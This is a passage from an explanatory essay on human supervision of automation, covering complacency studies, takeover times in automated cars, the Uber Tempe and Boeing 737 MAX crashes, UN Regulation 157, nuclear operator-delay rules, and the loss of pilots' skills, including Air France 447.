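Thackray and Touchstone suspected that their students did well because the instructions had stressed their role as a backup, and warned against generalising to systems that fail much less often. The students may also have done well because they had no job other than watching the screen. In the 1993 experiments, people who only had gauges to monitor also caught nearly every failure. The two results are reasonably consistent if complacency depends on having other work to do.

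*Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which people did visual tasks of various lengths before they saw a road scene that might contain a hazard. How long their eyes were off the road made no difference to how many imminent hazards they detected, or how fast. An obvious danger straight ahead seems to capture attention by itself once a person looks up. That is encouraging for systems that can alert the driver to look at the road, but a silent failure comes with no alert.

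The most cited evidence that supervisors stay attentive comes from Tesla owners. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined 18,928 disengagements of Autopilot, Tesla's steering and speed-control system. The researchers classed 8,729 of these as "tricky situations" and judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time. According to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6 per cent of cases and reacted promptly in another 4.5 per cent. None reacted slowly or missed the problem, and the remaining 4.9 per cent were classed as "other". The MIT team concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance".

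The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* replied that the data fell well short of disproving the safety concerns. The choice of events is certainly a weakness, because the researchers started from moments when Autopilot disengaged. If a driver overlooked a hazard, did nothing and came to no harm, the system stayed on and the lapse wasn't counted. The study therefore can't show how often drivers should have intervened but didn't.

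The figures are still informative about predictability. The drivers covered 323,384 miles, 34.8 per cent of them on Autopilot, and met an average of at least one tricky situation every 13 miles under automation. They had constant practice with a system whose weak points they could learn, and in nine cases out of ten they acted before the problem developed. This is how the driver of system B ought to behave. It is weak evidence of how the same people would do with a later version that required them to intervene only once in 10,000 miles.

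Another MIT team, Alberto Morando and colleagues, later measured where Autopilot drivers looked. Input reported that they analysed 290 occasions on which the driver chose to take back control. Drivers looked at the road less, and at things unrelated to driving more, before taking over than afterwards. The team thought that drivers might misunderstand the system's limits, as ForkLog reported, or grow bored with trying to stay alert. The two MIT studies can both be right, because drivers can look away more often and still catch the failures they expect, yet miss an unexpected one that happens during a long glance at the touchscreen.

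### The test-car death in Tempe

Companies that test self-driving cars pay people solely to supervise them, so these people may be expected to supervise better than motorists do. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The following account comes mainly from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

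The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, on the second lap of an established test route, and was doing 45 mph. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her from then on, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency like this one and relied on the operator to step in. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console and was looking down towards it. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

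The operator was neither tired nor impaired by alcohol or drugs, and she knew how the system worked. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching. It named her distraction as the probable cause, much as it later did for a driver using BlueCruise, but it also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and lacking adequate means of dealing with their complacency. The car had a camera pointing at the operator, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. According to Fortune (2019), the operator was watching a video. A second person in the car would have seen the phone, but less than five months before the crash, according to the same article, Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one.

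The NTSB called prolonged distraction of this kind "a typical effect of automation complacency". Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel had already objected to such explanations in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), calling complacency a folk concept that gives a familiar name to an event without explaining it. It is circular to say that an operator missed a hazard through complacency when the only evidence of complacency is that the operator missed the hazard. No evidence could count against that explanation, and it would fit almost any accident.

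The objection applies only partly to Tempe, where the investigators had video of the operator's eyes, so they did not have to infer from the crash that she was looking away. It is harder to show that the automation caused her to look away, because people also look at their phones in ordinary cars.

Parasuraman and Manzey answered by defining complacency in terms researchers can measure. A person is complacent if they check the automation less often than some standard requires and performance suffers as a result. The psychologist Neville Moray had pointed out that the standard is essential because even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking at one instrument when another fails, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. In the 1993 experiment, the group whose automation varied in reliability provides a partial standard, since they had the same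 three tasks and caught far more failures. Eye tracking gives more direct evidence. Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found that when an aid failed to flag a conflict, the air traffic controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it.

Dekker and Hollnagel were right about careless uses of the word "complacency", but their criticism doesn't undermine Parasuraman's definition. Under that definition, anyone who attributes an accident to complacency should first say how often the supervisor ought to have checked, and then show that the supervisor checked less often.

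### A checklist for estimating detection

The best estimate for a particular system comes from staging a failure and seeing who notices. The failure should come late in a session of realistic length, while participants are also doing their usual other work, and they should have no reason to expect it. Each participant gives only one result, because they will be on guard after the first failure, and this makes testing expensive. If all 20 people in a test notice the failure, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. To show with the usual 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one person in a hundred would miss it, an assessor needs about 300 people and no misses.

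If such a test is impractical, the assessor can at least compare the job with the conditions in the experiments. Parasuraman and Riley say that monitoring depends partly on workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how conspicuously it displays its state. The table adds other factors from the studies above.

| What to check | The supervisor is more likely to notice when | The supervisor is less likely to notice when |
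|---|---|---|
| Other work | Watching is the only task | Other tasks compete for attention |
| Time on watch | The watch has just begun, or follows a break | The watch has lasted more than 20 to 35 minutes |
| Frequency of failure | Failures are common enough to keep the person checking | The person has seldom or never seen a failure |
| Pattern of failure | The person knows where or when failures occur | The overall rate is steady but the next failure could come at any time |
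| Exceptions to the pattern | Nearly all dangerous failures fit it | A dangerous failure can occur where the person has learnt to relax |
| Visibility | The sign is obvious, lasts several seconds and comes with a sound | The sign is brief or faint, or the automation hides it by compensating |
| Harmless events | Few things need inspecting | The person has to inspect many harmless events to find a dangerous one |
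| Feedback | The person learns which failures they caught and missed | Misses without consequences go unremarked |
| Oversight | Someone checks how the supervisor is watching | The supervisor is alone with a phone and nobody reviews the recordings |

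## Estimating whether there is time to take over

A supervisor who notices a failure still needs enough time to deal with it. An assessor has to compare the time budget, from the first sign of the failure to the last useful moment to act, with the time people need. This comparison is especially important for people who respond slowly, because they are the most likely to crash.

### The steps of a takeover

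Suppose adaptive cruise control and lane centring are driving a car towards a stationary vehicle and do not react to it. The driver has to notice the vehicle, understand that it is not moving and that the automation is not slowing the car, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and act. The driver then has to stabilise the car, for example by straightening it after a swerve and checking the traffic behind. These steps overlap, and a driver may start braking before deciding whether to swerve as well.

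The budget ends before impact because braking takes time. Researchers who study cars, however, usually measure it from the system's takeover request to the point on the road where the system can no longer cope. By this measure, a car travelling at 120 km/h with a 7-second budget is 233 metres from that point. If there is an obstacle there, hard braking takes about 69 of those metres, so the driver has 4.9 seconds to start braking.

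### A stationary car at 110 km/h

At 110 km/h a car covers 30.6 metres every second. Suppose a stationary car first comes into view 150 metres ahead, round a bend or from behind a lorry that changes lanes, and the automation does not respond.

The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. On a dry road a car can brake at about 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 58 metres to stop. That leaves 92 metres, which the car covers in 3.0 seconds. On a wet road, at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 93 metres to stop, and the time budget shrinks to 1.9 seconds.

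| Time until the brakes are fully on | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Stops 61 m short | Stops 26 m short |
| 2 seconds | Stops 31 m short | Hits the car at 24 km/h |
| 2.7 seconds | Stops 9 m short | Hits it at 58 km/h |
| 3.5 seconds | Hits the car at 56 km/h | Hits it at 81 km/h |
| 4 seconds | Hits it at 80 km/h | Hits it at 92 km/h |
| 5 seconds | Hits it at 110 km/h | Hits it at 110 km/h |

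On the dry road, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to take over narrowly avoids a crash, while one who takes 4 seconds crashes at 80 km/h. Swerving may work when it is too late to stop, but only if the next lane is free, and checking that also takes time.

A driver who looks away just as the car comes into view has even less chance of taking over in time. The two cars meet after 4.9 seconds, but BlueCruise alerts a driver only after five seconds of looking away.

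### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared mean takeover times from 129 studies of cars with automation at SAE Level 2 or higher. Those means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles. In the example above, a driver who took 2.72 seconds would barely stop in time on a dry road and would crash on a wet one.

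Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, when they received only a visual warning or none, and when they had not already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect. The effect of practice matters when applying these results, because motorists have no such practice before their first emergency.

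Traffic can delay a takeover more than a distraction does. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level.

Drivers respond faster when the situation is more urgent, so a measured takeover time depends partly on how much time the experimenter allowed. In one study, drivers took 2.07 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. A mean of nearly 20 seconds therefore does not show that anyone needed 20 seconds. Drivers given little time tend to take over quickly but badly, and a very short mean may come from people who grabbed the wheel in alarm.

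Mean takeover times also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and those are the drivers an assessor should worry about. Many drivers take close to the average time, but a few take far longer. In another of the experiments, drivers talking on the phone took 2.32 seconds on average after a sound alert, with a standard deviation of 1.29 seconds. If the times followed a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, more than a fifth of the drivers would need over 3.0 seconds, which is all the time available on the dry road. One in 20 would need over 4.8 seconds and would hit the stationary car at more than 100 km/h. Even these estimates are optimistic, because the drivers in the experiment heard an alert and a driver approaching the stationary car would get no warning.

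Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers behind the 129-study analysis, warned in their lecture *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the mean times. They described collisions as outliers in the distribution. In the analysis, the spread of takeover times also rose with the mean, so whatever slows the average driver is likely to slow the slowest drivers by more.

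It is less clear how well the figures apply to real roads. Liang and colleagues analysed 1,143 takeovers in the records of four car manufacturers and calculated a mean time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the literature. They warn that times from simulators and real cars can differ substantially.

### Hands return before understanding

Some researchers measure takeover time up to when the driver's hands touch the wheel, and others up to when the driver first steers or brakes deliberately. Liang and colleagues prefer the second endpoint, usually defined as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent. They cite experiments in which the time to get hands and feet into position hardly varied between situations, probably because that movement is close to a reflex.

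Understanding the situation takes longer than reaching the controls because the person has to gather information. A driver can find the wheel without looking, but to know whether a lane change is safe, the driver has to look ahead, check the mirrors and judge how fast other cars are closing, one after another. The plant operators Bainbridge described also had to gather information before taking over, and they came in early because it took them longer.

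A system that treats a takeover as complete once the driver's hands are on the wheel may give control to somebody who does not yet know what is happening. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe, because the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation affect its quality. An assessor should also record what drivers did next, such as how hard they braked, how close they came to other vehicles and whether they checked the lane they moved into.

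### How much warning to give

Many experimenters give distracted drivers 7 seconds' warning. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this leaves drivers with a poor grasp of the situation, and researchers in the studies they list recommend 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of the 11 studies, however, the researchers recommended the longest warning they had tried, or a longer one. Those studies show that short warnings are inadequate but provide little evidence on whether warnings longer than those tested would be better.

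Longer warnings eventually stop helping. A driver who gets a request long before there is anything to see may mistake it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long this driver will take to respond in this situation and add a buffer. From the recommended times, they estimated a typical buffer of 6 seconds on top of a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The idea is sensible, but it depends on that prediction. Cameras that track where the driver is looking are a promising way to make it, though the evidence for them is still developing.

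### UN Regulation 157

Level 3 depends on that warning, because the driver may stop watching until the car asks for a takeover. UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for these "automated lane keeping systems" (ALKS) in the countries that apply it. According to *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the original version of the regulation allowed speeds up to 60 km/h in a single lane, which made the system mainly a traffic-jam assistant. The later version allows speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

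While the system is active, it must handle every situation, including its own failures. When it needs the driver back, it issues a request to intervene, which the regulation calls a *transition demand*. This warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds. The text published by MarkLines also requires the car to switch off any built-in screen the driver is using for something else, which removes one of the visual tasks that delay takeover.

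The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond to a demand to take over. If the driver does not respond, it begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin this manoeuvre immediately.

When the system can foresee a problem, such as the end of the motorway, it has to demand that the driver take over early enough for the car to stop before it gets there even if nobody responds. Driving for 10 seconds and then braking to a stop takes about 200 metres at 60 km/h and about 520 metres at 130 km/h. When an obstacle appears suddenly, the system cannot give 10 seconds' notice, so it has to brake or steer by itself.

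Ten seconds is more than most drivers in the experiments needed, but some will be slower. This is acceptable under the regulation because the car does not rely on the driver to avoid a crash. However, a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for drivers approaching from behind.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

The two German carmakers that sold Level 3 cars are now withdrawing the feature. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022 with a 60 km/h limit, which it later raised to 95 km/h. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that the US system worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that this year's updated S-Class and EQS came without Drive Pilot,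 and that the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, now says the system arrived too early.

BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, and Stellantis shelved one in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). The report attributes this to high costs, weak demand, the narrow conditions in which the systems worked, and manufacturers' liability while the systems were driving. Each country must also write the UN rules into national law, and only a few have done so, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic.

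Reports differ on whether Mercedes still plans a Level 3 system. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the company will skip Level 3 and aim for Level 4 after 2030. Auto.cz gives the same date for Level 4, but cites statements by Mercedes managers in June and October that a Level 3 successor for speeds of up to 130 km/h is still in development, with no launch date. Auto.cz's account is probably closer to the company's position.

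Regulators are still preparing for such cars. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which are expected to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). China is writing mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Meanwhile, Mercedes is promoting a Level 2 system that also works in cities. It helps drivers in many more places, but they have to watch the road throughout and are no longer guaranteed 10 seconds' notice.

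### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault in about four seconds. Two of its airliners then crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people on board.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up, and it read the angle from a single sensor on each flight. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. In 2016, Boeing increased the most that MCAS could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

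Boeing expected pilots to treat an unwanted MCAS movement as a "runaway stabiliser", a known fault with a memorised procedure. On that basis it rated the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". That rating did not require a second sensor, so Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would respond helped to determine the system's design.

To test the assumption, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a flight simulator and watched pilots respond. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) points out that Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to recognise several seemingly unrelated problems instead of the one in the simulator.

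Boeing also had a warning from its own tests. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's majority staff, describes a 2012 simulator session. One test pilot, with help from a colleague, dealt with the fault in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and judged the result catastrophic. An engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would be too slow. Boeing later recorded the ten-second finding in six internal documents, but the staff found no sign that it had told the FAA. The report also cites an international review in which aviation authorities could find no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times.

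On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew corrected it. After a pause while the flaps were out, it pushed more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully corrected all but the last few pushes. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several pushes, they used two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor and flew the rest of the way by hand.

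The FAA then issued an emergency directive that expanded the written procedure and stressed the cut-out switches. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 appear to have used those switches after MCAS pushed the nose down a second time. But the aircraft was still badly out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the control column. The flight data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived.

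These crews began correcting the aircraft's movements within seconds, as drivers quickly return their hands to the wheel, but had much more trouble working out the cause. The Lion Air crew had minutes, and each push they failed to cancel made the aircraft harder to hold. Training and experience may also have played a part, and the NTSB did not analyse the pilots' actions. Still, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, without the extra alarms. CBS News reported that Boeing later acknowledged its assumptions about response time were wrong.

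The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault, and to develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots. The FAA and the industry had already described the existing methods as unsatisfactory in a joint study in 2002. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required new software and simulator training. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The software changes matter most for the time budget, because pilots now have much less need to diagnose a fault quickly.

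### Thirty minutes in a nuclear control room

Nuclear engineers are more pessimistic about the operator. Under their standard, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), engineers analysing a serious accident that the plant's design must withstand, such as a broken coolant pipe, have to show that automatic safety systems can cope alone in the short term. The analysis cannot count on operators to diagnose the problem and act until after a cautious delay. The guide's example is 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

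Operators are free to act sooner, but the plant has to survive if they don't. Analysts may count an operator action after the delay only if they can show that conditions allow it, given the written procedures, the operators' training and the information the operators have. The delay must be justified for the particular reactor. The guide allows planned operator actions without this long delay for normal running and for more realistic studies of minor disturbances.

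A half-hour rule would be useless in a car, where nearly every emergency is over in seconds. A reactor can also shut itself down and start its own cooling, whereas an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. But designers of cars and aircraft can still follow the nuclear analyst's order of argument, which starts by showing that the plant is safe without quick human action. Boeing instead assumed quick human action and then decided how much protection the aircraft needed.

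### Failures faster than people

If a failure can cause harm before a slow but competent supervisor could understand it and act, the designer must not count on the supervisor to prevent that harm, even if supervisors are told to be quicker. The machine has to handle the failure itself, or the designer has to slow the failure down or keep the system out of conditions where it can happen.

For the stationary car, the obvious remedy is automatic braking that works at 110 km/h. Without it, the designer can lower the speed or increase the distance at which the driver can see the car. On a dry road, a driver who needs 4.8 seconds could stop in time from about 85 km/h if the car were visible at 150 metres, or from 110 km/h if it were visible at 205 metres. A manufacturer that can offer none of these remedies should not describe the driver as the safeguard against that failure.

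Automatic protection also needs care. MCAS was a fast automatic system, and one faulty sensor was enough to make it counteract the crew's inputs. If the protection can fail dangerously, the rule applies to that failure as well.

A predictable failure gives the supervisor more time because the first warning can come long before the failure. At 110 km/h, the driver of the hypothetical lane-keeping system B passes the sign for roadworks 2 km ahead about 65 seconds before the steering stops. The driver of system A, in a lane with 0.9 metres to spare on each side, has less than two seconds before the car leaves the lane if it drifts sideways at half a metre a second. Better interfaces can make some silent failures visible sooner, but they would have to gain about a minute to close that gap.

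## Keeping the supervisor's skills

Having enough time to take over helps only if the supervisor still knows how to do it. Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose both manual skill and knowledge, and studies of pilots suggest that they lose knowledge first.

### Hand skills and cognitive skills

Flying on instruments takes hand skills (scanning the instruments and moving the controls). It also takes cognitive skills, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is, remembering the next step, recognising that something is abnormal and choosing what to do about it.

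Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, describe a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their manual skills, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. US rules allow for this difference by letting pilots fly without passengers in good visibility after almost two years away, but on instruments only after six months or less.

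Airline pilots rarely stop flying for four months, but automation does much of the work, so they get less practice. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, finds the same difficulty in armies, where soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real in their careers.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Casner's team put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator for about five hours. A second pilot, working for the researchers, carried out instructions but offered no advice. The pilots flew some stretches on autopilot and others by hand. They also had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight computer that normally follows the route and draws it on a map. The researchers also simulated three instrument faults and secretly switched off the alerts that would have announced them.

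The pilots flew reasonably well by hand, although only two of them said they ever practised with all the aids off. They controlled their speed worst when they abandoned a landing and climbed away with some of the automation still on. Flying by hand with the automatic throttle and the *flight director*, a pair of bars that show where to point the nose, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with two when those aids were off as well.

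The pilots did worse at navigation. All but one could tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, and seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where to abandon the landing. Three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed this part without a recorded error.

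The three faults produced these results among the 16 pilots:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Worked out the fault | What happened to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings false | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 flew on until the stall warning |

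Nearly all the pilots noticed something was wrong, and their difficulties came afterwards. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter left their assigned altitude. With the false airspeeds, half the pilots set off the stall warning no more than twice, and the rest set it off four to 13 times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling indications in their airline's training did no better. Casner and colleagues suspect that such practice covers only a few familiar failures.

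The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With full automation, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when they flew by hand without aids. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that some pilots had stopped following what the automation was doing and so had lost the skill to do it themselves. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation among 16 people, and weaker pilots may simply be more distractible.

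Nobody tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the experiment does not measure how much skill they had lost. The cognitive tasks may also have been harder to begin with. Still, the pattern matches the 1971 result, and in that study the researchers knew how good the pilots had been.

In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. A few months afterwards, the figure was 22.4 per cent when they worked without the AI. Changes in patients or workload could account for some of the drop, because the study was observational, the patients before and after were different, and there was no comparison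 group of doctors who never used the AI.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in charge at 35,000 feet, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency. The copilot flying had 2,936 hours' experience and the one monitoring had 6,547.

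At ten past two in the morning, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The displayed speeds fell sharply, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight computers also changed the *control law*, the rules they use to turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. They switched from "normal law", which stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection.

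A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The pilot flying took control, countered a roll with large side-to-side movements, and pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded briefly. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said they had lost the speeds, and soon afterwards told him to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

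The stall warning came back 46 seconds after the disconnection and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled up again. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to drop. By the time the captain returned, a little over a minute and a half into the emergency, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its wings at more than 40 degrees to the airflow. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

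Skill was part of the problem. In alternate law the aircraft needed moderate corrections to keep its wings level and hardly any to hold its height, but the BEA called the pilot's nose-up inputs abrupt and excessive. Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. These failures reflected gaps in training more than the fading of old skills. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, and they had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. They had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise within the previous several months, but that version produced none of the messages they saw that night.

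The cockpit's displays and warnings made the pilots' job much harder. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the screen listed only consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director's bars disappeared and came back, and at one point showed a command to raise the nose while the stall warning was sounding. The aircraft also rejected readings of the wings' angle to the airflow whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the stall warning. Later in the fall, lowering the nose could therefore set off the warning, and raising the nose could stop it.

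It is hard to divide the accident between the two. The first pull on the stick came before most of the confusing messages, and the investigators attributed it to surprise and lack of practice. But crews in earlier incidents had also distrusted the stall warning and failed to use the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, which suggests that the design would have misled other pilots too. In the 747 simulator, 14 of 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, though they were in a different aircraft and not in real danger.

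A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, but in May 2026 an appeal court convicted both and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the first court had overlooked the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal.

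### Ways to keep skills alive

The simplest remedy is to fly by hand on ordinary flights. The FAA's 2022 circular on flightpath management encourages airlines to give pilots chances to do so when conditions are suitable. Casner and colleagues want pilots to do more than follow the flight director's bars by hand, as many do now, because that probably does not keep their instrument scan sharp. They also want more practice in navigation and diagnosis, which even well-trained pilots forget. Routine hand-flying still leaves a gap, because airline pilots do not normally fly by hand at cruising altitude, where the copilots of Flight 447 had to take over from the autopilot.

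A simulator can fill that gap if the failure comes as a surprise. The BEA found that crews mostly knew which failures they would face in training, and it recommended that European regulators add surprise. US airlines have since had to train pilots in full stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed. But blocked speed sensors can produce too many combinations of messages for any course to include them all. A failure that always looks the same is much easier to rehearse, which is another advantage of predictable automation. When failures vary, pilots need a response that works before they have diagnosed the problem, such as setting a known pitch and thrust.

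Rotating tasks distributes the available practice among operators but does not add to it. Pilots already take turns at flying and monitoring, and the more experienced copilot on Flight 447 had flown the outward leg to keep his qualification current. But long flights provide little practice to share. In the previous six months the captain had flown 346 hours and made 18 landings, about one for every 19 hours in the air. Rotation can help more in a plant, where a manager can move operators between a highly automated unit and one they still run largely by hand. This should preserve their general feel for a process, though not their knowledge of faults specific to the automated unit.

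Some designs keep the operator thinking while the automation works. When the 747 pilots had to navigate by beacon, their minds wandered from the flight only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent when the flight computer navigated. A display might provide part of this benefit if the crew had to give their own estimate of, say, when to begin the descent before seeing the computer's. Crews are already supposed to make such checks, but Casner and colleagues doubted whether people can keep monitoring closely when a system seldom fails. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an article on what AI designers can learn from aviation, suggests reversing the roles in some cases, so that the machine monitors the person. The person then gets the practice, but the automation saves less labour than intended.

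Better information can also reduce the skill needed in an emergency. The BEA asked regulators to consider a dedicated message for disagreeing airspeeds and a direct display of the wings' angle to the air. Either might have helped the copilots more than another hour of training, but the pilot flying would still have needed to learn to move the stick gently at 35,000 feet.

### Flying with fewer pilots

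Aircraft makers and airlines have considered letting one pilot fly alone in cruise while the other rests. The EU's aviation safety regulator, EASA, studied the idea and concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that it is as safe as having two pilots at the controls. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported that the agency had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030.

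The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, lists the main risks of having only one pilot at the controls as workload, unmanaged threats that turn into errors, incapacitation, fatigue and security. IFALPA opposes the idea and has jobs to protect, but its list is consistent with EASA's assessment. Flight 447 provides some support for keeping a second pilot. The second copilot saw the climb and told his colleague to descend, which a lone pilot would have had to work out while also flying and reading the messages. But having a second pilot did not ensure a correct response, since the two soon stopped coordinating and never agreed on what was wrong.

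A lone pilot would also lose some of the everyday practice that comes from explaining a plan to a colleague and hearing it questioned. In an emergency, the resting pilot might not arrive in time. Flight 447's captain took about a minute and a half to return to the cockpit. An airline that wanted to use one pilot in cruise would therefore have to show that this pilot can both fly and diagnose problems alone.

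### When people depart from the script

Most of these remedies try to make supervisors perform more consistently. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object that engineers treat human variability as a defect when it keeps many systems running. They distinguish work as designers imagine it from work as people do it. The two always differ, and people fill the gap by improvising.

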